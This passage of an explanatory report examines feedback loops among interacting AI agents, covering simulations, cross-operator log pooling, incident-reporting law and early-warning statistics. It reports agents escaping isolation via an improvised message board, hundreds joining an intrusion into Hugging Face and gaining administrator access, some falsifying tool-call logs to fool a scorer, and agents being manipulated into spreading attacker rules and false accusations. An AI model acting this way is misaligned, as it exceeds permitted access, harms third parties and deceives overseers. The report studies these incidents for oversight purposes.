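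Most of the study's other failures between agents are contagion. An outsider persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the outsider could still edit, and Ash sent the link to another agent without being asked. In a separate test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner got it to email a false accusation to its contacts. Neither account describes the rules or the accusation coming back to Ash and changing what it did next. Agents also resisted some attacks. For example, one refused to broadcast disguised malicious instructions to others. The study was designed to find failures rather than count them, so it gives no failure rates.

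### A lake with five fishers

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early simulation of language models sharing a resource. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what the others took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

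The five agents can take 10 tons each a month forever. But if one of them takes an extra ton in the first month, and all of them otherwise keep to 10, the lake starts the following months with 98, 96, 92, 84, 68 and 36 tons, and in month seven the agents take everything that is left. Any shortfall doubles every month unless the agents reduce their catches. An auditor who tested one of these agents alone on the lake would see it refill completely every month.

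GovSim contains a feedback loop by design, because each catch changes the fish stock available for later catches. Whether the stock lasts depends on how the agents respond. Of the fifteen models tested, GPT-4o did best. The shared resource, which was a lake, pasture or river depending on the scenario, lasted the full twelve months in 53.3% of its runs. Smaller models such as Llama-3-8B exhausted the resource in the first month.

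Two further experiments come closer to isolating the loop. Piatti and colleagues found that letting the agents communicate reduced overuse by 21%, so discussion was a correcting link in the loop. They also added a greedy newcomer to an established group of four GPT-4o agents, which lowered the survival rate from 53.3% to 33.3%. With five runs in each of three scenarios, that is a fall from eight of 15 runs to five. If the runs were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance almost half the time. Neither experiment measured how far a small disturbance travels around the loop.

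The models are now old, so the survival rates are weak evidence about current agents, but researchers still use the setting. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) extends it to self-government and cites studies from 2025 and 2026 on sanctions, reputation and elected leaders. In an interaction graph, each of these mechanisms adds links that could correct a disturbance. A proper test of any one mechanism would compare otherwise identical runs with and without it.

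### A market where everyone takes the first offer

Bansal and colleagues filled Magentic Marketplace with invented restaurants and building contractors. They used two market sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent looked for the lowest-priced business that met all the customer's requirements.

Every model tested strongly favoured the first offer it received. Agents accepted first offers in 60% to 100% of cases and hardly ever accepted third offers, so answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering later. Even the most balanced result, from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, was 60% for first offers and 13.3% for third offers. Customers' total benefit also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

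These results show correlated error without feedback. Bansal and colleagues describe their markets as static because neither the agents nor the environment learned from earlier purchases. They expect such a bias to make businesses compete on speed at the expense of quality, which would be a loop if buyers' agents then adapted to the worse offers. To test this, the sandbox would have to let businesses change their response times and products after each round of sales. Comparing the results with a run without those changes would show how much of the decline came from the loop.

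### Advisers that sell together

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a stock market in which AI agents manage many clients' savings. The agents follow programmed rules instead of running language models, but many of the parameters are based on real data. Market returns come from 8,312 days of trading in 20 large American stocks. One provider serves 80.5% of clients, which was its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. The correlation between different providers' opinions is 0.48, a figure taken from an earlier study of language models.

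In Kohli's simulation, each agent forms an opinion of every stock, checks its client's risk and trades. Half the agents reduce their holdings when volatility rises, and three in ten cut theirs by half after a 15% loss. The trades move prices, and the new prices feed into the next day's risk checks. Kohli measures how far the agents' own trading pushes the market down over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This fall was 0.62% when agents managed 1% of the market, 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%.

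An adviser with the same opinions that reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates, caused less selling. Worst-case falls with the continuous agents were 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with this slower adviser, although the estimate at a 5% share (1.82 ± 0.79) is imprecise. Kohli then changed one feature at a time in paired runs, with separate random sequences for market returns, clients, opinions and conversations.

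| Change from the baseline | Effect on the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equal providers | 0% ± 5 |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% ± 6 |
| Risk rules with more varied settings | −52% ± 6 |
| Slower trades, varied rules and a cap on trading in stress | −63% ± 4 |

Varying the models made no measurable difference, because an agent usually buys a stock it likes by selling another, which mostly moves money between stocks. But the risk rules make many agents cut their holdings across all stocks at the same time. Providers matter more when one fails. A false pessimistic signal to the provider with 80% of the agents pushed the market down by 1.05%, compared with 0.19% for one of ten equal providers.

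The model contains a feedback loop. Kohli defines its gain κ as the strength of the agents' reaction to a price change times the effect of their trades on the price. An initial fall grows to 1/(1 − κ) times its size. Even in a deliberately fragile version of the model, in which every agent had a risk rule, the estimated κ was only 0.06, enough to enlarge a fall by about 6%. On that estimate, most of the synchronised selling is a shared reaction to the same market turbulence, which is a confounder.

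The estimate may be too low. It relates the agents' trades to the previous day's return, whereas their volatility measure uses several weeks of data. The volatility rule also makes them sell after a large move in either direction, which a straight-line regression can't capture well. A link-cutting run would give a clearer answer. The simulation already keeps the returns the market would have had without the agents, so an investigator could supply only those to the risk checks and see how much of the selling disappeared.

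Kohli also proposes a fragility index that a regulator could calculate from totals, without seeing any client's data:

FI = 10,000 × Yσ√q / (1 − κ)

Here σ is the market's daily volatility, q is the standard deviation of the agents' combined daily trades as a share of trading volume, and Y measures how strongly trades move prices. Kohli generated 240 markets with random settings, calculated the index from the first half of each, and used it to forecast the worst-case fall in the second half. In 80 markets held back for testing, the index explained 56% of the variation in that fall, while the concentration of providers explained none. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.39 percentage points, which is large relative to the typical fall of 0.87%.

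Leaving κ out of the formula gave the same 56%. The index therefore predicts how much agents will sell together, but these tests give no evidence that it detects feedback. The test data also came from the same simulator whose behaviour the index forecasts, and Kohli acknowledges that data on real trading by such agents don't yet exist at scale.

### Do simulated agents behave like deployed ones?

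A sandbox for AI agents can run the same models that companies deploy, which gives it an advantage over most social simulations. But a deployed agent also has its operator's instructions, private data, tools and months of accumulated memory. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had some of these, but most of their actions still began with a human request, partly because their scheduled tasks often failed to run. A simulation that gives each agent a turn every round may create far more interaction than occurs in real deployments.

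People are harder to represent. *"Hot-Blooded" vs "Cold-Blooded"* (2026), a study that simulates childhood aggression, cites findings that language models make less sensitive decisions than people do and that larger models don't make more human-like choices. It also cites a review by Larooij and Törnberg that found checks on such simulations underdeveloped. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), some researchers have had models repeat classic psychology experiments and found the models unnaturally accurate. If a simulated shopper notices every false claim, it would break a feedback loop that real shoppers might keep going.

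Simulating a population with copies of one model can exaggerate how uniformly agents behave. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) notes that all five GovSim agents in a run use the same model. Piatti and colleagues also gave them identical instructions and switched off random word choice. If the errors of such agents have a correlation of 0.9, the average error of five agents varies about as much as that of 1.1 independent agents, or 1.7 at a correlation of 0.5. A simulation of identical agents may therefore swing between extremes that a mixed population would average out.

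But real populations may also be fairly uniform. Kohli calculates that, at today's concentration of providers, however many advisers there are, their opinions vary like those of about two independent investors. Perfectly equal providers would raise that number only to about 3.5. Uniformity also doesn't always make things worse. When Kohli's agents held stronger opinions, the worst-case fall was 1.44% with a single provider and 2.05% with fully independent opinions, because the many trades between stocks partly absorbed the common selling. Investigators therefore can't assume that testing with clones is the cautious choice, and have to test several mixes of agents.

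Most of these simulations leave out slow retraining. GovSim runs for only twelve simulated months, the agents in Magentic Marketplace don't learn, and Kohli's agents keep the same rules for five simulated years. Kohli's model also represents other investors only as a formula for price changes, so they can't notice the agents' selling and trade against it. A sandbox can simulate the year between training runs in an hour, but training a large model is still expensive. Researchers therefore have to use small models, as Wu and colleagues did, and hope that large ones respond in the same way.

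### Checking a simulation against events

A good fit to past data can be misleading. Kohli's simulated index had an annual volatility of 19.5% without agents and 19.7% with agents managing 15% of the market, and most other standard statistics barely changed. The fit therefore supports the model of the market but can't test the model of the AI agents, which is the part in question.

Kohli also replayed seven real crises with agents added. At a 10% share, the agents deepened the 2020 crash by 8.58 percentage points but made the 2008 crash slightly shallower. No historical record can confirm these results, because the agents were not part of the real crises.

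Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, use a stricter procedure. They first looked for the components that language-model agents need to reproduce human behaviour reported in two well-known papers. In one, people who punish someone for harming a third party signal that they can be trusted. The agents reproduced this only if they had individual personalities and could reason about what others think. Cross and colleagues then kept the design unchanged and simulated new conditions. Matching the published results is weak evidence on its own, because they chose the design that matched. Only a comparison with people in the new conditions would show that the agents can predict human behaviour.

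The same procedure would suit feedback loops, and the German petrol stations would be a hard test of it. An investigator could build pricing programs from what is known about the real ones, without adjusting them to match the outcome, and simulate a town with one adopter and a town with two. A convincing sandbox would show no rise in margins with one adopter and a large rise with two, beginning about a year after adoption. The fly book would be too easy a test, because entering the two pricing rules is enough to reproduce the prices.

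Even if a sandbox passes, its results could depend on a detail of wording. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for checking how robust such results are. For a feedback loop, such an audit would repeat the link-cutting experiment with rephrased instructions, another model and a different length of memory. If the amplification appears with only one phrasing, it is probably an artifact of that prompt.

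### What a calm simulation can't rule out

A single sandbox run in which a disturbance returns larger shows that a loop is possible. A run in which disturbances fade shows only that nothing grew through the links in the model, at the strengths and delays tested, for as long as the simulation lasted. In the two-agent example, disturbances fade when the cross-effects are 0.45. If customers who use both agents add another 0.1 in each direction and the investigator left them out of the model, disturbances grow in the real system even though they fade in the simulation.

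She and colleagues argue that a model of the environment needn't be accurate to be useful, since its purpose is to find which choices and conditions matter most. That is a fair reason to use a sandbox to decide which links to monitor, but not to declare a system safe. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining simulations with observed data and increasing an agent system's exposure in stages. The guide covers agents controlled by one organisation, which can at least list the connections between them, whereas independent operators have no such list.

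Researchers can miss a channel between agents even in a laboratory. After a dispute over a secret, Ash's owner told the agent to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash published its account on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents. A day later, acquaintances told the researchers that an agent outside the laboratory had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. If Ash had read that list and posted a reply, the feedback loop would have included an agent from outside the experiment.

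## Pooling incident reports and logs across operators

If Ash had replied to the outside agent, the laboratory and the outside agent's operator would each have held half of the exchange. Reid and colleagues call this a population-scale monitoring gap. An organisation can see everything its own agents do and still miss the wider pattern they belong to. They recommend that organisations whose agents interact make shared incident reporting a condition of taking part. Whether shared reports would reveal a loop depends on what they contain.

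### Three logs and one circle

Suppose a bakery chain's agent, A, orders flour from a wholesaler. The wholesaler's agent, B, raises its price by 0.8% for every 1% orders rise. A forecasting company's agent, C, reads that price and raises its index of expected shortages by 1.5% for every 1% the price rises. Agent A reads the index and orders 1% more flour for every 1% the index rises.

The wholesaler's log shows A's effect on B, the forecaster's log shows B's effect on C, and the bakery's log shows C's effect on A. Each response looks sensible. The bakery sees the shortage index climbing, but as far as it can tell, the cause could be a bad harvest. Only someone with all three logs can multiply the effects and get a loop gain of 0.8 × 1.5 × 1 = 1.2. If a round takes a day, the deviation of orders, prices and forecasts from normal grows by 20% a day and doubles in about four days.

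Estimating the loop's gain from joined logs combines the errors in the individual logs. If each of the three effects has a standard error of 10%, their product has a standard error of about 17%, so the estimated gain is 1.2 ± 0.2, only about one standard error above 1. Investigators could use the joined logs to establish that the loop exists long before they could establish that it amplifies anything.

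### What the records need to contain

| Field | What an investigator can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Synchronised times | Whether the order came before the price change |
| Counterparties | Whose output the agent read and who received its own |
| Persistent agent identifier | Whether two logs describe the same agent |
| Model version | Whether an update caused the change |
| Data sources | Whether two agents reacted to the same news |
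| Near misses | Whether a smaller version of the event happened before |

The identifier has to stay the same when the model version changes, or every update will look like a new agent entering the market. Other operators also have to be able to recognize it. If the bakery is listed as "client 112" in the forecaster's log and under an account number in the wholesaler's, nobody can join the two logs without a key. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from November 2026, makes the same point about existing logging tools, finding that recording exchanges across agent and system boundaries takes extra information about how the parties relate.

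Clock errors cause subtler problems. Suppose the wholesaler's clock is three seconds slow. The bakery orders at 12:00:00 and the wholesaler's agent responds one second later, but its log records 11:59:58, so the response seems to come before the order. The forecaster's agent reacts one second after the response, but that lag appears to be four seconds. The two apparent lags, −2 and 4 seconds, still add up to the true total of 2. Constant clock errors cancel over a complete trip round a loop, so an investigator with good identifiers could measure how long the trip takes even if the clocks are wrong. Without identifiers, the investigator has to match events by time, and the slow clock can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect.

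*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on what a report about a compromised AI agent should record. Their list includes what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, the tools it used, who delegated the task to it, and the version of the protocol through which agents communicated. The list is expert opinion about security incidents and has not been tested for finding feedback loops, but it would serve that purpose too.

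### What joined logs showed in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

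The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' reasoning and actions. The board didn't show who had read a post or acted on it. Each transcript showed what one agent had read and done, but not where its instructions had started. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, the investigators could follow influence through several agents. One coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board during its active periods, yet 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that descended from its assignments, often because other agents had passed parts of the work on. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from about 17% to 48%, but counting only direct messages would probably have understated that agent's influence.

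The joined records also contain closed paths, in which agents posted requests, others ran experiments and posted the results, and those results changed what the first agents asked for next. It is harder to tell whether the loop amplified itself. Messages became much more frequent up to 11 July, but OpenAI also launched more sets of agents on 10 and 11 July, so part of the growth came from outside the loop. Nobody can separate the two causes by rerunning those days without the board.

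Several of the fields in the table were missing or unreliable. The transcripts recorded when an agent started and stopped but not when it took each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. Agents chose their own names, and two agents with the same task both used names beginning with PHASEONE. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that agents had deliberately falsified, mostly as obvious small tests. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents meant to deceive an automated scorer rather than people, but a falsified log misleads people too. Operators therefore need to record exchanges somewhere that the agents can't write to.

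The analysis cost about $400,000 in computing credits. The investigators had so much to read that they left much of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident. They warn that it made mistakes and may have been too charitable to the agents it read about. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important beyond what they mention.

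All these records came from one company, and connecting them to Hugging Face required a second match, against Hugging Face's own records. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an intruder had taken them. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had found. Each company held one side of these three matches, and by comparing them the companies discovered within a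 day that they were investigating the same incident.

Earlier warnings had stayed inside OpenAI. An internal team noticed message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked it to an evaluation in which agents were using an improvised message board, and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, they found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal system. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' communication. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company failed to act on. A shared register would have listed them as near misses, and three within six weeks might have drawn more attention than each alert did separately.

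### The flash crash and the audit trail that followed

Stock markets have combined records across operators for the longest time. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. The two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published a joint staff report on the crash on 30 September, almost five months later.

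According to that report, a mutual-fund company's program began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, at 2:32 pm. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, then began to resell them, largely to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the program sell faster. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

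Under the 9% rule, the program had to sell about one more contract for every 11 traded. If each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts being traded, its own sales generated enough volume to keep it selling. The regulators did not calculate this threshold. A test on an earlier day's recorded volume would have missed the loop, because recorded volume doesn't respond to the program's sales.

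In April 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and said that these orders had contributed to the crash. Even the joint 2010 report had not identified his part in it.

In 2012 the SEC required exchanges and brokers to build a Consolidated Audit Trail, a single database of orders, changes, cancellations and trades. It has most of the fields in the table. Brokers must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of an official standard, and each customer keeps one identifier across brokers. But brokers began reporting to it only in June 2020, ten years after the crash. It also covers shares and listed options but not futures, so if the E-Mini selling were repeated, investigators would still have to join the records of two regulators.

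Concerns about privacy and cost have since weakened the trail. In February 2025 the SEC stopped requiring the names, addresses and birth years of individual customers, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court overturned the SEC's order on how to divide the costs. The database was working by then, but its budget was unsettled. An equivalent for AI agents would be harder to build, because stock exchanges already had a regulator, a common format for orders and a legal duty to keep records.

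### Current reporting rules

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to covering feedback loops because it requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and, where relevant, to analyse their interaction with other AI systems. But it doesn't require different providers to combine their records. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, summarised in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, describes monitoring as collecting data from an AI system and turning them into indicators of how that system is working. The Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have dropped the requirement for a harmonised monitoring plan, according to a document from the Council of the EU. Such a plan might have made different providers' records easier to compare.

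Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, defined as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The word "indirectly" could cover harm that passed through another company's agent. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* explains that a provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or finds one reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident (10 days for a death and 2 days for the most serious cases). A provider can start with an incomplete report. But a company that holds only one of three logs may never find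 the link likely enough to report.

The duty to report incidents also starts at least 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that a report would draw on. Pustozerova and colleagues state that Article 73, which covers reporting, has applied since 2 August 2026. The Act's logging duties are in Chapter III. A&O Shearman (2026) gives that chapter's new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The logging duties require operators to keep logs for at least six months, which is short for slow loops. At the German petrol stations, an operator that kept logs for only six months could have deleted the earliest ones before margins began to rise.

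*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) opened a consultation on how to apply Article 73. In response, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, objected that the draft assumed that each incident involves one system and one occurrence. They want the guidance to cover harm that arises from interaction or builds up over many events, and to give users, researchers and whistleblowers a way to report. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version, so it is unclear whether it accepted any of this.

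The criticism is fair, but new guidance could fix only part of the problem. One of the critics' examples, the German fuel market, is the best-documented loop between commercial agents, and it would probably stay outside Article 73 even if the guidance addressed interacting systems. Fuel pricing isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and higher margins don't clearly fit any of the four kinds of serious harm.

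Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI told European regulators about the July incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California and New York have since passed reporting laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports must include the date of the incident, a short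 description, why it qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit.

Two further schemes cover a wider range of systems. The OECD's 2025 common reporting framework sets out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident so that governments can compare cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, is a public collection of cases of harm and near harm. It groups news articles and other reports about the same event and names the alleged developer, deployer and harmed parties.

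| Scheme | What leads to a record | Main gap for finding loops |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Routine monitoring by the provider | Each provider analyses its own system |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm linked to a high-risk system | Leaves out near misses and most pricing agents |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident at a frontier developer | Leaves out simple agents and smaller companies |
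| RAISE Act | Safety incident at a large frontier developer | Same as SB 53 |
| OECD framework | A government or other body adopts the criteria | Describes an event, not a series of exchanges |
| AI Incident Database | Public reports of harm or near harm | Contains only what outsiders noticed |

An investigator can use these schemes to identify events that deserve a closer look, and perhaps to find out whom to ask for logs. None of the schemes was built to collect synchronised logs or to give a running agent an identifier that other operators would recognise.

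In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October 2026 memo on New York's law, Matias and Zhang of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab argue that a threshold based on training cost or computing power can't account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where they run. Such a threshold would also leave out simple agents such as the booksellers' pricing rules. Matias and Zhang also want reporting duties to extend along the whole supply chain, since the developer of an open-weight model can't see what happens on other people's computers. If one of the three agents in the flour example ran on such a model and its operator had no duty to report, even diligent reports from the other two would not show the whole loop.

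### Why operators hold back

Under-reporting hampers a search for loops more than a count of accidents. If each operator reports half of its incidents, independently of the others, a national total will be about half the true figure, and a statistician can correct it. But when a loop runs through three operators, all three will report the same event only one time in eight. Even if each reports 90% of the time, at least one of the three reports will be missing in more than a quarter of cases.

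Companies may not want to share incident reports because prompts, tool lists and model versions can reveal how a product works. Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit this by damaging a system just to force its operator to file a detailed report. They therefore separate what an operator should log from what it should disclose. A regulator or court might see the full record, while the public version would contain only broad categories, each with enough cases to hide any single company. This protects operators but removes the counterparties and exact times needed to find feedback loops, so a trusted party would have to combine the full records before those details are removed.

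Logs from agents that deal with the public also contain people's messages. Removing names isn't enough to protect their privacy, since attackers can recover sensitive information even from pseudonymised or aggregated data, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes. Some evidence may never reach a pool, because the company that deploys a system can't always monitor what users put into the system's context window.

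Competition law makes it especially difficult to pool logs from pricing agents. Rivals who exchange current prices can break the law even if they never agree on a price, and a pool meant to detect tacit collusion could help cause it. US antitrust agencies used to protect some exchanges of price data in health care if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers took part, and none supplied more than a quarter of the data. They withdrew that guidance in 2023. A pool on those terms could still reconstruct an old loop, but a three-month delay is far too long for the flour loop, which doubles every four days.

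Liability discourages reporting too. The first company to report may look responsible for an incident that three companies caused together. The Commission's reporting template for general-purpose models states that reporting isn't an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but an injured customer can still sue. Fernández Ashman and colleagues report that several insurers want to exclude AI liabilities caused by systemic risks, which would leave companies with more to lose from a candid report.

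Aviation suggests that these incentives can change. EU aviation rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, require the removal of identifying details, and protect people who report. Pustozerova and colleagues use these rules to show that compulsory reporting and fair treatment can coexist. But airlines rarely profit from near misses, whereas both petrol stations profited from higher margins. Regulators would probably have to demand evidence of a feedback loop that profits the operators.

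### Measuring correlation without sharing the data

Some questions need only totals, and operators can calculate a total without showing one another their figures. The technique is called secure aggregation. Suppose three companies' agents bought 4, −1 and 6 units of a share today, where a minus sign means a sale. Each pair of companies secretly agrees on a random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 17, B and C choose 8, and C and A choose 5, the companies submit

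A: 4 + 17 − 5 = 16

B: −1 − 17 + 8 = −10

C: 6 − 8 + 5 = 3

The submissions add up to 9, the same total as the true figures, because each random number is added once and subtracted once. If the companies draw the numbers from a large enough range and use arithmetic that wraps around at the end of that range, as hours do on a clock, a single submission reveals nothing about that company's true figure.

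Repeating this every day gives the variance of the total, V. The companies can submit their own standard deviations and variances in the same way, which gives the sum of the standard deviations, S₁, and the sum of the variances, S₂. The average correlation between their trades, with more weight on larger traders, is then

ρ = (V − S₂) / (S₁² − S₂)

If 20 equal companies each have a standard deviation of 1, a variance of 20 in their combined total means no correlation between them, and a variance of 115 means a correlation of 0.25. At 0.25, the daily swings in the total are about 2.4 times as large as they would be if the companies traded independently. A regulator could track this correlation without seeing any client's account. The fragility index from Kohli's simulated market also requires only totals.

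Correlation still doesn't show a loop, since all 20 agents may be reading the same news. But the totals can reveal influence if one company also randomly perturbs its own trades. The company subtracts its own trades from the next day's total and regresses the remainder on the noise it added. The slope measures the combined reaction of all the other agents. This would show whether a disturbance spreads, but not which rival passed it on. Nobody seems to have tried combining totals with randomised perturbation on deployed agents.

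Secure aggregation protects companies only in a large enough group. With two members, each can subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's. If a company leaves for a day and little else changes, the drop in the total reveals roughly how much it had been trading. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that competitors could also submit crafted reports and combine them with published totals to learn about a rival's incident. Adding a little random noise to each published total limits such leaks but makes the correlation less precise. Secure aggregation does not verify that companies submit their real figures, so someone still has to audit a sample of the underlying logs.

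### Reports that arrive after the harm

Most incident rules require a report only after harm has occurred, because harm is easier to define than danger. This delay is worse with a feedback loop, because most of the loop's growth comes at the end. If a disturbance grows by 10% a round and becomes harmful at 1,000 times its original size, it takes about 72 rounds to become harmful. It reaches a tenth of the harmful size only about 24 rounds before that.

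If a loop takes 24 rounds to grow from a tenth of the harmful level to the full level, programs that reprice every hour will get there in a day. A rule that required a report at the lower level would give a day's notice if the report were immediate, but Article 73's 15-day limit would allow 360 more rounds before the report was due. For models that retrain once a year, the 24 rounds would take 24 years, so even an annual report would arrive in time. Written reports therefore suit loops that run through training data, while fast markets need an automatic pause like the one that stopped the E-Mini selling.

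A report that comes too late to stop a feedback loop can still prevent a second one. The price of the fly book was climbing again within four days of its collapse, so a report filed on the day of the crash would have come in time for the second climb.

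## Signs that a loop is close to amplifying

A feedback loop can show warning signs before it amplifies anything. As its gain rises towards 1, disturbances still fade, but more slowly, which researchers call critical slowing down. This can appear in a single agent's log, so auditors could look for it even when other operators won't share their logs.

### Slower recovery and wider swings

The simplest model of a disturbed system is

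x(t+1) = a x(t) + noise

where x is an output's distance from its normal value and a is the share of a deviation that remains after one round. Each round keeps a² of the old variance and adds the variance of the new noise, so the variance settles at 1/(1 − a²) times that of the noise. The half-life of a disturbance is ln 0.5 / ln a rounds. The correlation between one value and the next, called the lag-1 autocorrelation, is simply a.

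| a | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance | Half-life in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 13.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 69 |

In the two-agent matrix, the largest eigenvalue takes the place of a. Suppose each agent receives independent noise. With no links between the agents, agent 1's output has an autocorrelation of 0.5 and a variance of 1.3. With cross-effects of 0.45, the largest eigenvalue is 0.95, and agent 1's output has an autocorrelation of 0.87 and a variance of 5.6. Its operator could therefore notice the slowing from agent 1's log alone. The autocorrelation understates the danger a little, because the output mixes the slow pattern with one that fades almost at once. The log also doesn't indicate that agent 2 is the cause.

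Ecologists and climate scientists worked out much of this theory. Marten Scheffer and nine co-authors reviewed it in *Nature* in 2009, and Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, bases a thesis chapter on that review. In many of the models they cover, recovery begins to slow well before the threshold. The most direct test is to push the system slightly and time its return. The push can be small enough not to risk setting off the collapse. A shop can do this more easily than an ecologist studying a savannah, by moving its prices by 1%, as it would in the noise test. Dakos also compared several warning signs in three models of spreading deserts, and found that only recovery time was reliable throughout.

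When a loop overcorrects, autocorrelation can fall as the loop gets close to amplifying, so a rise is the wrong sign to look for. In Piliouras and Yu's group of forecasters, each update multiplies a small deviation by a number that falls towards −1 as the agents' influence grows. Autocorrelation falls with it, while the variance rises as in the table. A loop with delays may swing back and forth for many rounds, and the warning sign is then that the swings take longer to die out.

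### From a log to a signal

To look for slowing in a log, a monitor subtracts a smoothed version of the series, which leaves the fluctuations. It calculates their variance and lag-1 autocorrelation within a window, often half the length of the record, then moves the window forward one step and repeats. Kendall's τ summarises the trend in each measure. It is the number of pairs of readings in which the later one is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means the readings rose at every step.

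*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) applied this method to eight ancient climate shifts. Autocorrelation rose before all eight, with τ between 0.17 and 0.83. But neighbouring windows share nearly all their data, so measured autocorrelation can drift upwards for a long stretch even in a stable series. The researchers therefore ran the same analysis on randomised series with similar statistical properties. Four of the eight rises could well have been chance, although the probability of the whole set arising by chance was about 0.003. The three clearest cases had the most data, more than 450 points each.

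Short windows give noisy estimates. If a is 0.9, an autocorrelation from 100 rounds has a standard error of about 0.04, so two such windows can't reliably distinguish 0.90 from 0.95. Windows of 1,000 rounds can, but collecting one takes six weeks for a program that reprices every hour and is impractical for a model that retrains once a year. Estimates from long windows also lag behind changes in a. If a climbs steadily from 0.9 to 1 within the window, the estimate at the end will be near 0.95, even though the loop has already reached the threshold.

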